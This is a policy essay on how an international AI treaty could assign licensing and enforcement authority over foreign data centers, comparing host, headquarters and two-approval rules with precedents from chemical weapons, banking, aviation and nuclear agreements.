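Without a treaty, Malaysia, the United States and China could each require a different licence check at the same data center, and none would have to help the others enforce theirs. American officials are not allowed to switch off a cluster in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, but Malaysia could agree by treaty to switch it off whenever an American regulator found that a customer had no valid AI licence.

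Because a treaty binds governments rather than companies, Malaysia would still need a domestic law that specifies whom operators must refuse and sets penalties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty also creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it, so governments negotiating an AI treaty would need a plan for data centers in countries that stayed out.

Governments have already divided authority over chemicals, banks, aircraft and nuclear fuel, where the owner, the site and the supplier can also be in different countries.

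### Chemical weapons: territory and nationals abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) makes each member responsible for chemical weapons that it owns or that are in any place "under its jurisdiction or control". Members must also ensure that toxic chemicals in those places serve only permitted purposes. The word "control" extends the duty beyond a state's borders, for example to foreign territory that its army occupies. The duty would not normally cover a foreign factory just because a private company from that state owned it.

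Members must make the banned activities crimes, and must apply those laws to their own nationals anywhere in the world, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If an AI treaty copied this wording, Malaysia would be responsible for the data center in the running example. The United States would have to make it a crime for an American manager in Kuala Lumpur to serve an unlicensed developer, but would not have to criminalize the same conduct by the manager's employer. To cover the employer, negotiators would need to add companies to the wording and decide whether a foreign subsidiary has its parent's nationality.

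The Convention also covers weapons that one state keeps in another. The host must make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year. An AI treaty could similarly give the host state some responsibility for a data embassy on its territory.

Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been slow to pass the laws it requires. On July 31, 2024, 27 years after the Convention took effect, 128 members (66 percent) had laws covering all the initial measures that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons looks for, 36 had laws covering some, and 29 had none (OPCW, 2024). Yet 183 members had submitted the required report on their national measures, so an AI agency should not treat a report as proof of a working law. These figures may overstate the problem, since a country with little chemical industry has less reason to hurry. Large AI clusters are in fewer countries,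 and a single host without a law could matter a great deal.

The Convention is a weaker guide to disputes between members. Because it bans chemical weapons outright, a company can obey two governments that both enforce the ban. Under an AI licence system, some training is legal, so two governments could reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

### Banks: home and host supervisors

Bank supervisors in home and host countries have long had to share authority over banks that may lawfully operate in both. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, first divided the work in 1975, after the German bank Herstatt failed. Under the committee's 1983 revision, the home supervisor is mainly responsible for the solvency of a foreign branch, while the home and host supervisors share responsibility for the solvency of a subsidiary. The host supervisor takes the lead in checking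 whether branches and subsidiaries have enough cash to meet their payments.

The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed how a company could escape this system. Its holding company was registered in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. No supervisor oversaw the whole group effectively, and regulators closed it in July 1991 after uncovering massive fraud. The next year, the Basel Committee said both the home and host supervisors should consent before a bank opens a foreign establishment. It also said that the home supervisor should be able to get information from the establishment, and that the host may restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervision is inadequate.

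The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 18, when the home country's rules are stricter than the host's, countries should require banks to apply the home rules at foreign branches and majority-owned subsidiaries, as far as the host's law allows. If the host's law prevents this, the bank must take other precautions and tell its home supervisor, which may ultimately ask it to close the business there.

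This is a close precedent for a licence check imposed through a parent company. But a host state could defeat the home country's rule with a blocking statute, and the home supervisor could then do little except make the company leave that state. The Basel and FATF standards are also not treaties. Countries write them into their own laws, partly because FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with those countries.

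### Aircraft: transferring duties between states

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the state where an aircraft is registered oversees its airworthiness and its crew's licences. This is awkward if, say, a leasing company registers an aircraft in Ireland and a Malaysian airline flies it. The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980), from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, addressed this by adding Article 83 bis. Ireland can agree to transfer some or all of the duties listed in the article to Malaysia, and is then "relieved of responsibility" for them. The transfer affects other members only after the two states have registered and published their agreement or notified those members directly.

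The registering state still has responsibilities after the transfer, including monitoring the other state's safety oversight (ICAO, 2026). The state that takes over the duties may not delegate them further without the registering state's agreement, and third states need laws that recognize the transfer. ICAO also maintains a public web page on the system, the *Article 83 bis Repository*.

The United States could use a similar agreement to make Malaysia responsible for supervising a particular data center, and promise to stop giving the parent company orders about that site's customers. Singapore could then look up which government to contact about a suspicious computing job. The legal structure fits well, but governments are more likely to disagree for political reasons about whether a Chinese-owned company should train a powerful model than about whether an aircraft is safe.

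States have made limited use of Article 83 bis. It needed 98 ratifications and took effect only on June 20, 1997, almost 17 years after its adoption. By October 2015 it had 166 parties, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015). But ICAO audit teams reviewed agreements signed under the article and found that most transferred none of the listed duties. Many instead dealt with surveillance that was already the job of the airline's state. The duties that were transferred mostly concerned pilot licences. An AI treaty could reduce this problem with a standard form that named the state responsible for each duty.

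### Nuclear material: the supplier's consent

American nuclear cooperation agreements give continuing authority to a third party, the supplier. The buyer's government promises not to enrich, reprocess or pass on the supplied material without American consent. The promise also covers material produced in a reactor that the United States supplied. Japan therefore needs American consent to reprocess certain spent fuel in its own plants. In a 1988 agreement, the United States gave that consent in advance for listed facilities, so Japan does not have to ask each time.

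An AI treaty could give chip suppliers a similar right. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a study by Hawkins and others that distinguishes three levels of sovereignty over computing, based on territory, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. In a nuclear agreement, the host's government accepts the supplier's authority. If Malaysia likewise agreed that large clusters of American chips would serve only licensed developers, the United States would have a firmer legal basis for claiming authority over those clusters than the foreign direct product rule, which it adopted on its own.

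The supplier's right would not cover other countries' chips, and the supplier might demand unrelated concessions in return for its consent. Advance consent for approved data centers would give it fewer chances to bargain this way.

### What AI proposals say about jurisdiction

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known proposal for applying the aviation and banking models to AI. Under this proposal, an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license large models, the companies that train them and data centers above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, so they would in effect have to check customers' licences.

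The organization would assess both a country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Smaller states could ask it to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. One version would make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that enforcement happened by default and governments didn't have to agree on a punishment each time. But Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could start a chain of changes that weakened or ended the agreement.

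The proposal is less clear about companies that operate in several countries. It gives states the task of regulating "domestic firms". In the running example, the subsidiary could count as a domestic firm in Malaysia, where it was formed, or in the United States, because of its parent. States could also monitor foreign companies directly, but Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial and think it could make certification less valuable.

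A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Each member would have to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions" and stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limits. The draft's list of 20 defined terms does not include "jurisdiction".

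The Singapore company's planned run of 1.06 × 10^26 operations would be about 100 times the treaty's limit. For a run of 5 × 10^23, American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve it in writing. This is a two-key system, but the two leading AI powers hold the keys, wherever the data center or its parent company is located. Malaysia might have to report the run because of the site, and Singapore because of the developer. Reporting it twice would do little harm, but the draft would need a clearer rule if both countries also issued licences.

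Scher and colleagues would by default bar chip sales to countries outside the treaty, though customers there could still rent monitored chips in member countries. For Taiwan, which might be unable to join, they point to its existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A host state that could not or did not want to join an AI treaty could accept inspections in the same way.

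*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) concentrates on when a limit on training should be relaxed or end, not on which state should enforce it. The paper assumes that NATO countries and China sign, while some less capable states stay out. It recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. That might be too short if a host state already had the chips, since a developer could begin training there as soon as the notice expired. The treaty could keep the licence check in force after withdrawal for chips that the host received while it was a member, as American nuclear agreements generally do for material already supplied.

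Two states could divide authority between themselves before any worldwide treaty exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes bilateral agreements as well as multilateral ones, including Belfield's proposal for a non-proliferation treaty covering advanced AI chips. In the running example, Malaysia and the United States could agree on who supervises the data center.

### Three rules for the same data center

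A treaty could set a common standard for AI licences, require operators to check them, and give the final decision about a customer to the host state, the headquarters state or both.

Under a host rule, Malaysia would decide whether the Singapore company passed the check, and the United States would promise not to overrule it through the parent company. Under a headquarters rule, the United States would decide and Malaysia would enforce the decision. Under a two-approval rule, the job could go ahead only if both agreed.

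As long as the Singapore company has no licence, all three rules should lead to a refusal. If Singapore grants it a licence that Malaysia accepts but the United States considers unsafe, the company could train its model under the host rule but not under the other two.

The table returns to the unlicensed customer and changes one fact at a time.

| Situation | Rule | Who checks the operator | Who punishes | Remaining gap |
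|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the states have joined | Host | Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia may enforce the rule weakly |
| | Headquarters | The United States, with Malaysian help | The United States punishes the parent; Malaysia punishes the subsidiary | The United States may favor its own companies |
| | Two approvals | Both | Either | A dispute can also stop a licensed job |
| Malaysia is outside the treaty | Host | Nobody | Nobody | The treaty does not cover the data center |
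| | Headquarters | The United States, through the parent | The United States, the parent only | No local inspection, and Malaysia could forbid compliance |
| | Two approvals | The United States, through the parent | The United States, the parent only | It is unclear whether Malaysia's silence means refusal |
| The United States is outside the treaty | Host | Malaysia | Malaysia | The parent could withhold records or lock out local staff |
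| | Headquarters | Nobody | Nobody | No member has the power to decide |
| | Two approvals | Malaysia | Malaysia | It is unclear whether American silence means refusal |
| The chips are not American | Any | The same states as when all have joined | The same states | The United States cannot add pressure by withholding chips |

*"Nobody" means that no state has a treaty duty to act. A state could still use its ordinary laws.*

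A treaty could combine the host and headquarters rules, since each can work where the other fails. The host state would normally decide, and the headquarters state would take over if the host had not joined the treaty or had lost its certification. If the headquarters state had not joined, the host would still decide. If both states were outside the treaty, nothing would cover the data center except perhaps a condition attached to its chips.

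The switch to non-American chips would matter more if the operator were Malaysian-owned, because there would then be no American parent to order either.

### Havens, dominance and deadlock

The main objection to the host rule is that countries could compete for data centers by enforcing it weakly. Heim and colleagues say their scheme for regulating AI through cloud companies depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. The chemical weapons figures suggest that some governments would be slow even to pass the law.

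Certification is a partial answer. If inspectors found that Malaysia was not enforcing the check, the decision could pass to the headquarters state, and other members could stop sending chips. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. The treaty's penalties would work best on hosts that depend on foreign companies and chips. They would be much weaker against the United States and China, which together had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips in the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

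The headquarters rule would concentrate power, because all six companies in the census were American or Chinese. It would have given Washington or Beijing the decision at all 52 AI cloud regions in other countries. The census left out smaller companies, but host states would still have reason to fear that a headquarters state would use licence decisions to exclude its rivals' companies.

The treaty could require the headquarters state to apply the common standard and give written reasons, and let the host appeal to an independent panel. Appeals would help most against a refusal with an obvious political motive. They would help less if the headquarters state approved customers too easily to benefit its own cloud companies, because the host might not know enough to object. The host would also need access to the records and the right to stop a dangerous job, which would bring the system close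 to requiring two approvals.

Requiring two approvals would catch more mistakes but also block more legitimate work. Suppose each state wrongly approves 10 percent of unsafe jobs and wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

unsafe jobs approved by both = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent

safe jobs refused by at least one = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 10 percent

The safety benefit would be smaller if both governments relied on the same misleading report. Delay could also be expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, 40,000 chips left idle for 30 days would cost the operator

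40,000 × $2 × 720 ≈ $58 million

in lost rent. A government could threaten such a delay to win concessions in unrelated trade talks.

Deadlines and a short list of permitted reasons for refusal would help. The treaty could also follow the 1992 bank standards, under which both supervisors approve a new foreign establishment but not each of its customers. Malaysia and the United States could jointly approve the data center's procedures once, then let Malaysia handle individual customers. They could reserve joint approval of individual training runs for the very largest, where a mistake might do the most damage and a few weeks' delay would be easier to justify.

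### Recognizing another country's licence

A developer should not have to repeat its safety tests in every country where it rents chips. Trager and colleagues point to aviation, where China accepts foreign flight crew licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Malaysia could similarly accept an AI licence from Singapore if Singapore was certified. The operator would need to verify one standard document, and Malaysian inspectors would still check that the job matched the licence.

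The treaty would have to say which state could issue the licence. If any member state could, developers might form a subsidiary in the most lenient one. This would be harder if only the home state of the developer's ultimate parent company could issue it, but in the running example China would then decide even if the engineers and managers were all in Singapore. A compromise would let Singapore issue the licence after giving China and Malaysia a fixed time to object.

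Each licence could list the developer's affiliates, the maximum number of operations across all countries and the places where the developer may perform them. *Beyond Training* describes services from Amazon, Google and Anthropic that already let customers restrict where they run models. Operators would need similar controls for training, and would have to share usage totals to detect a developer using the same licence in several countries at once.

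A treaty that required Malaysia to recognise Singapore's licences would also need an emergency exception. If Malaysia had evidence that a licensed model was dangerous, it could suspend the computing job while Singapore reviewed the licence. Without a time limit, Malaysia could use the exception as a permanent veto.

### Conflicting orders and blocking statutes

Even with a clear division of authority, an operator could receive an American order to stop a job and a Malaysian order to continue. The treaty could give the order to stop temporary priority, because the developer can save its progress and resume later, whereas nobody can reliably recall a finished model once copies have spread. Similarly, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities.

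A stop order might expire after 14 days unless an independent panel extended it. After that, the state with authority under the treaty would decide. For the 40,000-chip cluster, a 14-day stop would cost about $27 million in rent. Making a government pay for stops the panel found unjustified would discourage it from using them against foreign competitors. But it might also make a poorer host hesitate to stop a dangerous job, so the panel should excuse reasonable mistakes.

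The treaty would also need to suspend blocking statutes. One possible clause is: "No member may punish a person for refusing, suspending or reporting a customer as this treaty requires." The clause would have to cover fines, private lawsuits and court orders to restore service, since an operator could otherwise obey the treaty and still owe the customer damages.

Some laws already allow for such a clause. China's 2021 blocking rules exempt foreign measures that apply abroad under a treaty China has joined, and France's 1968 law on foreign requests for evidence is also subject to treaties. The EU could leave treaty measures off the list of laws that its blocking statute covers. China would need to promise separately not to declare treaty measures improper under Decree 835.

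In many countries, signing the treaty would not be enough to protect an operator in court. Malaysia's parliament would have to put the clause into domestic law. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts cannot enforce some treaty obligations until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The treaty could require each member to pass these laws before its companies became eligible for mutual recognition.

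The clause should protect only what the treaty requires. If the Singapore company had a valid AI licence but an operator refused to serve it because of section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies, the clause would not protect the refusal, and China or Malaysia could still forbid it. To help courts distinguish refusals the treaty requires from other refusals, each treaty order could carry a number that the operator could verify in a shared register without revealing the customer's records. The United States would then have to exempt licensed developers from section 744.24 or leave its companies exposed to conflicting orders.
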